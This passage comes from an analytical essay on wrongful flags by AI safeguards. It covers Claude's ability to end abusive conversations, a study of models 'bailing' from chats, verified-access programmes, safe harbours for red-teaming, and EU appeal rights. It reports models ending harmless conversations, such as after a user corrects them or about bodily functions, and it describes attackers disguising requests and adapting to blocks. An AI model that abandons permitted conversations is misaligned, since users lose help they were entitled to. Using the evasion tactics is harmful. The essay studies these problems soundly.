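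The policy also covers people who use Claude through other companies' products. Those products may not let Claude end a chat, and it's unclear what Anthropic would do about a cruel user there.

### Can a model tell that cruelty has no purpose?

The rule applies only to cruelty "with no discernible purpose", but users may have a purpose they don't tell the chatbot. For example, an actor may be rehearsing a bully's lines, or someone may be practising for a meeting with an abusive relative.

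Researchers are a particularly difficult case. The rule exempts them, but those testing how Claude responds to cruelty may have to hide the test, because announcing it could change the response. Ensign and colleagues list the effect of abusive users as an open question and suggest having another model play the abuser. The transcript would then fit the rule's description, because it would contain sustained cruelty and no visible reason for it.

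Warnings help because they give people a chance to explain themselves or stop. Suppose that 1,000 users have been hostile for many messages, and 700 of them are frustrated, writing fiction or testing the model. Suppose also that each warning is ignored by 20% of these benign users and 60% of the cruel ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Warnings ignored | Benign users remaining | Cruel users remaining | Share who are cruel |
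|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| One | 140 | 180 | 56% |
| Two | 28 | 108 | 79% |
| Three | about 6 | about 65 | 92% |

Claude would be wrong 70% of the time if it ended the conversation before giving any warning, and 8% of the time if it did so after three warnings.

The calculation assumes that a benign user who ignored one warning is no more likely than before to ignore the next. This assumption fails for a researcher who plans to ignore every warning, and perhaps for someone too upset to take the warnings in. Warnings would therefore protect most frustrated customers but not these two groups.

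Cruel users can also falsely claim to be writing a novel. If Claude believes them, the abuse continues. Whether that matters depends largely on whether Claude has any welfare.

### What happened when researchers let models leave

Ensign and colleagues tested when language models leave conversations if they have the option, which the paper calls "bailing". The researchers have ties to Anthropic: Ensign was in its fellowship programme, and Fish is its model welfare researcher. They compared three ways of leaving:

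| Method | How the model leaves | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | It calls a function. | It may lose track of the option in a long conversation. |
| String | It writes a particular word. | The word can appear in the user's chat. |
| Prompt | After each reply, a temporary message asks whether it wants to continue. | It may misread the question, and the order of the options affects its choice. |

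None of these methods actually ended a conversation, and the instructions told the models so. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, didn't always act accordingly. In one case it called the tool 13 times before writing the story the user had asked for. A working tool would have closed the chat at the first call.

The researchers used realistic conversations from two sources, a quarter of WildChat's English conversations and a collection from ShareGPT. Three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2b and GLM-4-32B) responded to every user message, with the earlier conversation as context. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model, the method and the collection.

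Those rates are probably too high because the earlier replies in each transcript came from ChatGPT. In a separate test, models left more often after another model's reply than after their own. Ensign and colleagues estimate that this inflated the rates by up to four times, but they can't fully explain the effect.

The other reason is that Qwen often misread the temporary message. It treated the message as the next text to translate if the user had been asking for translations, or as the missing document if the user had forgotten to attach one. These mistakes accounted for 1,852 of the 8,319 WildChat cases (22%) in which Qwen appeared to choose to leave. Asking Qwen to confirm its choice caught only 3 of the 1,852, and letting it reason first caught 166.

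After allowing for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate a range of 0.06% to 7%. I would treat this as a low estimate because they apply the largest correction for ChatGPT's replies to every rate. The 22% correction should also apply only to the prompt method.

The models had good reason to leave some of the conversations, so neither range is a false-positive rate. The conversations they left included 3,614 with sexual or similarly explicit content. Another 728, probably all from one user, were about fish dying from farts, so a single odd user can noticeably change the rate of leaving.

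### Which harmless conversations did they leave?

Qwen sometimes ended the conversation after a user correctly pointed out its mistake. The reason it gave was that it could no longer be trusted to give accurate information. Such explanations are unreliable, but on a real service it would be absurd for a user to lose the conversation because they corrected an error.

Models also left some conversations about mental health, writer's block and normal bodily functions, and some in which the user typed in capital letters. Harmless role-play could also make them leave, possibly because they associate role-play with jailbreaks. Ensign and colleagues call these cases "overbail" and warn that leaving a conversation about the body could make a user feel ashamed for no reason.

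They also ran a small test on 59 neutral prompts, which comes closer to measuring false positives. Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, an outlier, chose to leave 59% of the time when the message listed leaving first and 11% when it listed continuing first.

Changing the wording mostly affected how often models left conversations, rather than which kinds they left. Switching between the tool, the string and the prompt did change which conversations they left, so an operator who tests one method and then installs another can't assume that the same harmless users will be unaffected.

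The researchers also wrote BailBench, a set of 1,630 single messages based on situations in which models had left, about 90% of them harmful requests. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models, so most models rarely left even when the request was harmful. Jailbreaks made two Qwen models refuse less but leave more. With one jailbreak, a Qwen model was willing to answer but chose to leave in up to 34% of cases, compared with at most 2% without a jailbreak.

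BailBench contains no abusive users or long arguments, so it doesn't test the situation Anthropic's cruelty rule addresses. The experiments also let models leave whenever they wanted, whereas Claude's instructions allow it only as a last resort. Claude probably leaves far fewer harmless conversations than these models did. Ensign and colleagues think its instructions may be strict enough to keep it in some conversations it ought to be able to leave.

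### How often does Claude end conversations?

Anthropic said in 2025 that the vast majority of users would never notice Claude's ability to end conversations. According to Goa, the company had published no figures by October 2026 to check this against. Its count of banned accounts can't be used, because ending a conversation leaves the account open. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter describes trying and failing to make Claude end a conversation. This is consistent with the feature being rarely used, but it is only one attempt.

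Even if Anthropic is right that endings are very rare, most of them could be mistakes. Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations is cruel enough to justify an ending, and Claude ends 90% of those and 1 in 100,000 of the others. In 10 million conversations, it would correctly end 90 and wrongly end about 100. Just over half of the endings would be wrong, even though more than 99.99% of conversations would continue normally.

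Developers would naturally report an error rate in a system card, the long report they publish with a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, includes a welfare assessment. In automated interviews, the model described itself as "consistently negative" about dealing with abusive users. But when interviewers asked directly, it mostly preferred trying to help these users over leaving the conversation.

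These answers concern the model's preferences. To measure wrongful endings, testers would need to give the model a working tool for ending conversations, run it in harmless conversations that are angry, dark or distressing, and count how many it ended. If it ended none of 3,000, they could be fairly confident that its error rate on such conversations was below 0.1%.

### What does a wrong ending cost the user?

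For most people, it costs a minute or two. They open a new chat and repeat the question, perhaps feeling insulted.

Wrongly ending a conversation does more harm when it contains hours of work. A new chat doesn't automatically include all the decisions and corrections from the old one, though Claude's optional memory can carry some context across. Branching from a recent message usually preserves more, because the new branch keeps everything before that point. Anthropic's 2025 announcement described branching for its chat apps, so it's unclear from that how easily a programmer could recover a closed session in Claude Code.

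The most serious mistake is ending a conversation with a person in crisis. Somebody in despair may be cruel to a chatbot because nobody else is awake, and may take the closed conversation as another rejection. The exception for people at risk should prevent this, but only if the model detects the danger.

Suppose that, without the exception for people in crisis, Claude would wrongly end 1 in 1,000 conversations with angry people in crisis, and that it recognises 95% of crises. If the two errors were independent, the exception would reduce the rate to 1 in 20,000. They probably aren't, because a person whose distress appears only as insults is both easier to mistake for a cruel user and harder to recognise as someone at risk. The real rate could therefore be closer to 1 in 1,000.

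A company could reduce the harm from wrongly ending a conversation by making the ending less final. Ensign and colleagues describe Auren, a personal-growth app built on Claude, in which the model can block a user for a limited time and lengthen the block after repeated or very serious abuse. They also suggest letting the model stay silent without closing the chat. It could then respond once the user calms down or changes the subject, but silence would still be a poor response to someone in crisis.

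### Is the feature worth its mistakes?

Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. It presents the feature as an easy precaution in case Claude does, and cites tests in which Claude Opus 4 showed apparent distress with users who wanted harmful content. Goa reports that in April 2025 Fish put the chance that Claude or another current model is conscious at about 15%.

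Whether the precaution does little harm depends partly on its error rate. Suppose sparing a conscious model one abusive conversation does as much good as a wrong ending does harm to a user. If Claude makes ten correct endings for each wrong one, the feature's expected benefit to models outweighs its harm to users when the chance of consciousness is above 10%. If half the endings are wrong, the expected benefit equals the harm only if the model is certain to be conscious. People may weigh the two harms very differently, but they can't make this calculation without a published error rate.

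Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AI systems aren't conscious, that consciousness very probably requires a living body, and that calling the question uncertain creates a false balance. He also considers Anthropic's reasoning circular, because the company trains Claude on a constitution that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, and Claude then expresses the same uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself a 15% to 20% chance of being conscious, according to its system card, which Goa quotes, but on this view that estimate isn't evidence either way.

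The circularity argument is strong against what Claude says about itself. It is weaker against the behaviour Ensign and colleagues observed, because Qwen, Gemma and GLM, which other companies trained, also left conversations. But leaving is poor evidence of distress, because more than a fifth of Qwen's apparent decisions to leave were misunderstandings. Anthropic can reply that it needs only a real possibility that models have welfare, and Suleyman's biological argument doesn't rule that out, since he accepts that the science of consciousness isn't settled.

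Suleyman worries mainly about control, because he expects a model that believes it has rights to be much harder to restrain. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* reports that when an interviewer asked whether Microsoft might adopt similar protections, he answered, "Not while I'm around." Ensign and colleagues speculate instead that models may misbehave more when they can't leave situations that conflict with their preferences, but neither side has tested its prediction.

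The control argument is about telling a model in training that its welfare matters, so it doesn't apply to every way of ending a conversation. Bing ended conversations in 2023 without appealing to welfare. A company that agreed with Suleyman could still use a separate classifier to close abusive chats.

The exit option may also create false positives. Ensign and colleagues mention a concern that instructions about leaving could lead a model to expect hostile users and trust users less. Developers could check this by giving a model the same harmless conversations with and without the exit option and comparing how often it refuses.

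Another argument for the feature doesn't depend on chatbots being conscious. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic Lets Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 End Conversations* argues that abuse should have consequences because people may learn social habits from chatbots. That is plausible, but the commenter offers no evidence that ending a chat makes anyone kinder.

That discussion also includes the objection that the feature can't seriously protect the model, since an abusive user can carry on almost immediately. This also limits any deterrent effect. Anthropic could lock abusive users out for a day, which would protect the model better and perhaps discourage more abuse, but it would also lock out everyone it misjudged for a day.

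## How can wrong flags be prevented or put right?

Recalibrating a detector or adding a second stage reduces wrong flags, but some remain at any useful threshold. These do less damage if the first response is mild and easy to undo. The other remedies give the company more evidence before it acts or give the user a way to reverse the decision afterwards.

### Matching the response to the evidence

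Elkan's rule compares acting with not acting, but a service usually has more than two options and can choose whichever has the lowest expected cost. Take the invented costs used earlier, 20 units for a missed attack and 1 for a wrong refusal. Suppose that asking an innocent user to explain a request costs 0.1, and that the question stops 30% of attacks because some attackers give up or give themselves away. If p is the probability of an attack, the expected costs are:

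- answering: 20p
- asking first: 14p + 0.1 × (1 − p)
- refusing: 1 − p

Answering has the lowest expected loss when p, the probability that a flag is correct, is below about 1.6%. Asking has the lowest between there and about 6%, and refusing does above that. In the million-conversation example, 1.8% of the flags from the detector with the 5% false-positive rate (FPR) were correct, so the service should ask. It should refuse when using the detector with the 1% FPR, because 8.3% of that detector's flags were correct.

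If every attacker lies well, asking a clarifying question stops no attacks and only annoys people. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who hid their location and the purpose of their work, and such users would have an answer ready. Clarifying questions are therefore better suited to ambiguous wording, such as "how do I kill this process", than to requests that would be dangerous to answer if the user were lying.

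A model can safely answer part of a request whether or not the user is honest. For example, a medical student who asks about nerve agents can learn how the antidote works without learning how to make the poison. But the model has to judge correctly which part is dangerous, and an attacker can collect harmless-looking pieces from several conversations.

Switching to a weaker model after a flag lets the user continue, but there is some evidence that fewer tasks get solved. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* compares Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable solved 55.8% of the tasks and Mythos 60.9%. When the safeguards interrupted a cybersecurity task, the older Opus 4.8 finished it. If the safeguards explain the whole gap, they prevented Fable from solving about one in twelve of the tasks it would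 otherwise have solved. Some of the gap may be chance, and the effect may be smaller for the many programmers who do less security work than the test contains.

Changing the rules can also reduce interruptions. Anthropic expects about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. It also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop comes from letting the model look for software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic previously blocked on purpose. This change helps defenders as well as attackers searching for a way in.

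While it lasts, a pause stops an attack as completely as a ban does. Anthropic can put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity, and members then see a button to request a review. An innocent organisation loses access only while it waits, but this affects all its members, including those whose own accounts are in good standing. A pause is therefore mild only if someone reviews the case quickly.

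### How many cases can people review?

Anthropic's totals for the first half of 2026 give an idea of the workload. If a reviewer needed ten minutes per case and spent 30 hours a week on cases, they would get through 4,680 cases in six months.

| What reviewers read | Cases | Hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ban, before it takes effect | 11.4 million | 1.9 million | about 2,400 |
| Every appeal | 398,000 | 66,000 | about 85 |
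| A random 1% of bans | 114,000 | 19,000 | about 24 |
| A random 10,000 bans | 10,000 | 1,700 | about 2 |

Many of the bans are probably for spam or unsupported locations, and each of those should take less than ten minutes to review. A company could also limit advance review to bans based on what someone wrote, where context matters most. Waiting for review gives real attackers more time, unless the company pauses the account in the meantime.

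Human review can't make up for a detector with a high false positive rate. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirm 10% of innocent cases. In the million-conversation example, the detector with the 0.05% FPR raised 900 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones. Review leaves 810 correct and 50 wrong, so 94% of the confirmed flags are correct, which meets the 90% threshold for a ban calculated earlier. The detector with the 1% FPR raised 9,990 wrong flags. Review leaves 810 correct and 999 wrong, so only 45% are correct. A second reviewer whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's would raise that to 88%, still below the threshold. With either detector, the first review also wrongly clears 90 real attacks.

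Human review also means that somebody reads private conversations. Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would store business customers' data on infrastructure the customers control and, by default, leave any human review to them. This would help keep employees' conversations private from Anthropic, but not from their employer. Companies would also have to investigate their own staff, which could be awkward if the suspect is senior.

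### Error targets for groups

A company could publish a maximum false positive rate for particular groups, such as biologists or speakers of African American English, because a low average can hide a high rate in a small group. Checking that the rate stays within this maximum takes only a few hundred benign messages from each group. Volunteers can supply these messages, so nobody has to guess users' race or disability from their chats.

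Meeting the target may be harder. Raising the threshold for everyone lets more attacks through, and raising it only for biologists requires knowing who they are. Better training data can sometimes avoid the trade-off, as a small amount of dialect text did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Better data is less likely to be enough in biology, because a vaccine developer and a weapons maker may need to grow the same pathogen.

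### Verified access for professionals

By verifying users, a company can learn who is asking, which it can't tell from the chat log. In 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from its weapons classifiers after manually checking their organisations' legitimacy, information security and compliance with its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI have since set up formal verification programmes.

Vetting works by making attacks rarer among the people admitted. If it reduced attacks from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000, the share of correct flags from the detector with the 5% false positive rate would fall from 1.8% to 0.09%, and there would be much less reason to block. But an attacker who steals a verified account also gets the looser safeguards, which explains why applicants must answer so many questions about passwords and keys.

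Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, sets out three tiers. OpenAI says its counterpart, Daybreak, has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Fewer blocks on malware analysis, incident response and checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
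| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Adds high-risk testing of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models; normally none of the change applies to the newest |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models too, and access to some specialised ones |

An individual who applies to Anthropic must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The company aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It has no target for Specialized Access, which it reviews with the US government. Red Team organisations must also confirm that they use background checks and company-controlled devices. By default, everyone in the programme must accept data retention and human review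 of automated flags.

Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from doing permitted work. In an email that Fintable (2026) reproduced, the company invites approved customers to report a suspected false positive through a special form and says staff will review the specific block. OpenAI similarly asks approved users to send its support team the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. Neither company publishes how often it still wrongly blocks approved users, so there is no measure yet of how well verification works.

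Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. When Fable 5.1 launched in September 2026, Anthropic had enrolled only the program's first participants, in partnership with the US government. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI accepts only organisations, which must verify their identity, have a suitable research purpose and name someone responsible for insider threats. OpenAI acknowledges on a separate page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

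### Who is left out?

Anthropic invites independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters (people paid for reporting security flaws) to apply for Defense Access. But it offers the programme only on paid plans, and individuals cannot get the tier that covers penetration testing. A self-employed tester would first have to qualify as a firm, which requires either a recognised accreditation or similar proof, or a business at least a year old with two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Students and hobbyists who practise on their own machines will rarely meet those conditions, though they may be doing nothing wrong.

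OpenAI lets individuals apply only for Blue, and they must be at least 18. The eligibility checks it lists for them include the user's plan, identity verification and hardware security keys, which are small devices used to log in. Its biology programme counts "institutionally supervised scientific education" as an approved use, so a university could cover its students, but an amateur biologist or a researcher between jobs cannot apply alone.

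*Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O’Shei, 2026) argues that such programmes protect companies that can afford compliance work but leave out the independent maintainers whose code those companies use. Anthropic's Defense tier answers part of this objection, because maintainers can apply and get a decision within days. The objection is stronger against GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most capable security model, which requires a further approval after Red approval. Still, opening that model to everyone would also give it to attackers, and O’Shei accepts that restricting it buys time.

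A larger gap is that the programmes cover only cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's cyber programme leaves the company's safeguards in every other field unchanged. Verification therefore does not help a content moderator who quotes threats, a novelist who writes violent role-play or someone whose dialect raises a toxicity score. Better detectors are the only reasonable remedy for flags caused by dialect, because nobody should have to prove their identity to use their own dialect.

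### A safe harbour for safety research

Anthropic allows security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, but forbids jailbreaking its own products without prior authorisation. A flag on a researcher who jailbreaks its chatbot without authorisation is therefore correct under the rules, even if the research would make the chatbot safer. To protect such researchers, the company has to change the rule, because a more accurate detector would only catch the jailbreaks more reliably.

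*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, companies would promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts for their research. The technical safe harbour matters more for wrong bans, since an automated system can close an account long before lawyers are involved.

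An attacker can claim to be a researcher. The proposal addresses this by letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vouch for people in advance, and by offering an independently reviewed appeal to those whom a company suspends anyway. Like verified access, advance vouching is harder to get for people without an institution. Appeals are open to more people, but users lose their accounts while they wait.

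Protection for good-faith researchers also needs conditions that a reviewer can check. A company could protect researchers who use only test accounts, report serious weaknesses privately and never distribute dangerous output. The reviewer could then judge what somebody did instead of what they say they intended. A genuine researcher could still obtain something harmful and lose control of it, so a safe harbour for weapons topics would probably need advance approval as well.

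### What EU law requires after a restriction

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services, which store information at users' request, to explain certain restrictions. It applies when a service removes content, suspends some or all of its service or closes an account because what the user provided was illegal or broke the terms. The statement of reasons must give:

- the type of restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territory
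- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- any use of automated means to find the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term in question, and why the content breaks it
- the ways to challenge the decision

If the service has the user's contact details, it must send this by the time the restriction takes effect. The requirement doesn't apply to deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which includes much spam.

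Article 20 adds a right to complain, but only against online platforms, meaning hosting services that also distribute users' information to the public. Platforms must accept complaints electronically and for free for at least six months after the decision. They must reverse mistakes without undue delay and explain the outcome. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which platforms may not fully automate. Small companies are mostly exempt.

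The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the Act's definitions don't fit chatbots well. It probably applies as described below, though courts could read the definitions differently.

| Feature or restriction | Reasons under Article 17 | Complaints under Article 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban over saved private chats | Probably, if storing them counts as hosting | Probably not, because the chats aren't public |
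| Action against a public forum post or shared video | Yes | Yes, unless sharing is only a minor feature of the service |
| Blocked reply or switch to a weaker model | Doubtful, because the chatbot wrote or would have written the reply | Probably not |
| Ban for an unsupported location | Probably not, because the reason isn't the user's content | Probably not |

The right to complain is strongest for public features, such as OpenAI's developer forum, but people are most often wrongly flagged in private chats.

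### How Anthropic's appeals compare

Banned users appeal through a form, and Anthropic's Safeguards team can then investigate. People who receive a warning can contest it by e-mail. Developers' warnings depend on the amount of violating behaviour across the whole account, so a developer may be held responsible for what many customers typed.

Anthropic's published procedure offers little compared with Articles 17 and 20. It lists general reasons for bans but doesn't commit Anthropic to identifying the message, saying whether software made the decision, explaining why an appeal failed or meeting a deadline. Anthropic says replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch and more e-mail. Delay is hardly surprising with nearly 400,000 appeals in six months, but it may cause most of the harm to someone who needs the account for work.

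The complaints about Fable 5 that reached the press mostly concerned blocks, and users have even less recourse against a block than against a ban. The disease modeller whose sessions triggered the filter at "hello!" had no ban to appeal. Ordinary users can send feedback, which Anthropic says helps it improve its filters, but only customers in the cyber programme have a form that promises a review of the particular block. Extending that form to everyone would be expensive. Anthropic could spend less by reviewing a block only after the same user has reported several similar ones, which would find the people for whom the detector fails systematically.

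Letting banned users export their data limits what they lose, even if an appeal takes months. But Anthropic may restrict what they can access depending on the alleged violation, so someone wrongly accused of the worst conduct may lose the most. There is good reason to withhold abuse images or weapons instructions, but not the same user's tax notes, so Anthropic could apply the restriction to individual conversations.

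Anthropic's policy forbids using another account to get around a ban. A wrongly banned user who opens one to finish a piece of work while waiting for a review has therefore broken a rule, and a reviewer could uphold a second ban for that even after finding that the first was a mistake.

To fully restore a wrongly banned account, a provider would have to bring back the user's saved conversations and paid time. It would also have to delete the mistaken flags from the user's record so that they don't count towards a stricter filter or another ban.

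### Does explaining a flag help attackers?

Companies have a reason to say little about why they flagged a message, because an attacker who sees which sentence triggered the flag can change it and try again. Anthropic says that sophisticated actors already disguise dangerous biology as ordinary research, and the users in Tom's Guide's report did something similar. These cases show that attackers adapt to safeguards, but not that explanations helped them, since people can also learn from the blocks themselves.

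How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on the action it explains. When a message is blocked, the attacker already knows that something in it was wrong, and a determined one can find out more by trial and error. Naming the subject adds little, since the attacker knows what the message asked for. A ban after weeks of silent monitoring may be the first feedback the attacker gets, so a notice listing every suspicious message would reveal which ones the detector caught and which it missed.

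Telling users which category of abuse they were flagged for avoids most of this problem. A security teacher who reads "We closed your account because of repeated requests about making malware" knows what to contest, but doesn't learn the score, the threshold or the wording that raised the score. Anthropic already names the topics that Fable passes to another model, such as toxicology and penetration testing, so it evidently thinks that doing so won't defeat its classifiers.

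A notice that names only a category can be too vague to contest, however. A toxicologist who asks only about biology can't tell from the label "biology" which conversations were flagged. For a ban, the notice could add the dates and identify one or two representative conversations, which the user wrote and can already look up. Article 17 seems to allow this compromise, because it requires reasons to be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, and companies must disclose that they used automation but don't have to publish how the detector works.

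In the few cases where even that would expose a method, an independent reviewer could see the full evidence in confidence and tell the user only the result. The user would still have to answer an accusation without knowing all of it, which is hard to justify when the suspected offence is swearing but easier when it is work on a biological weapon.
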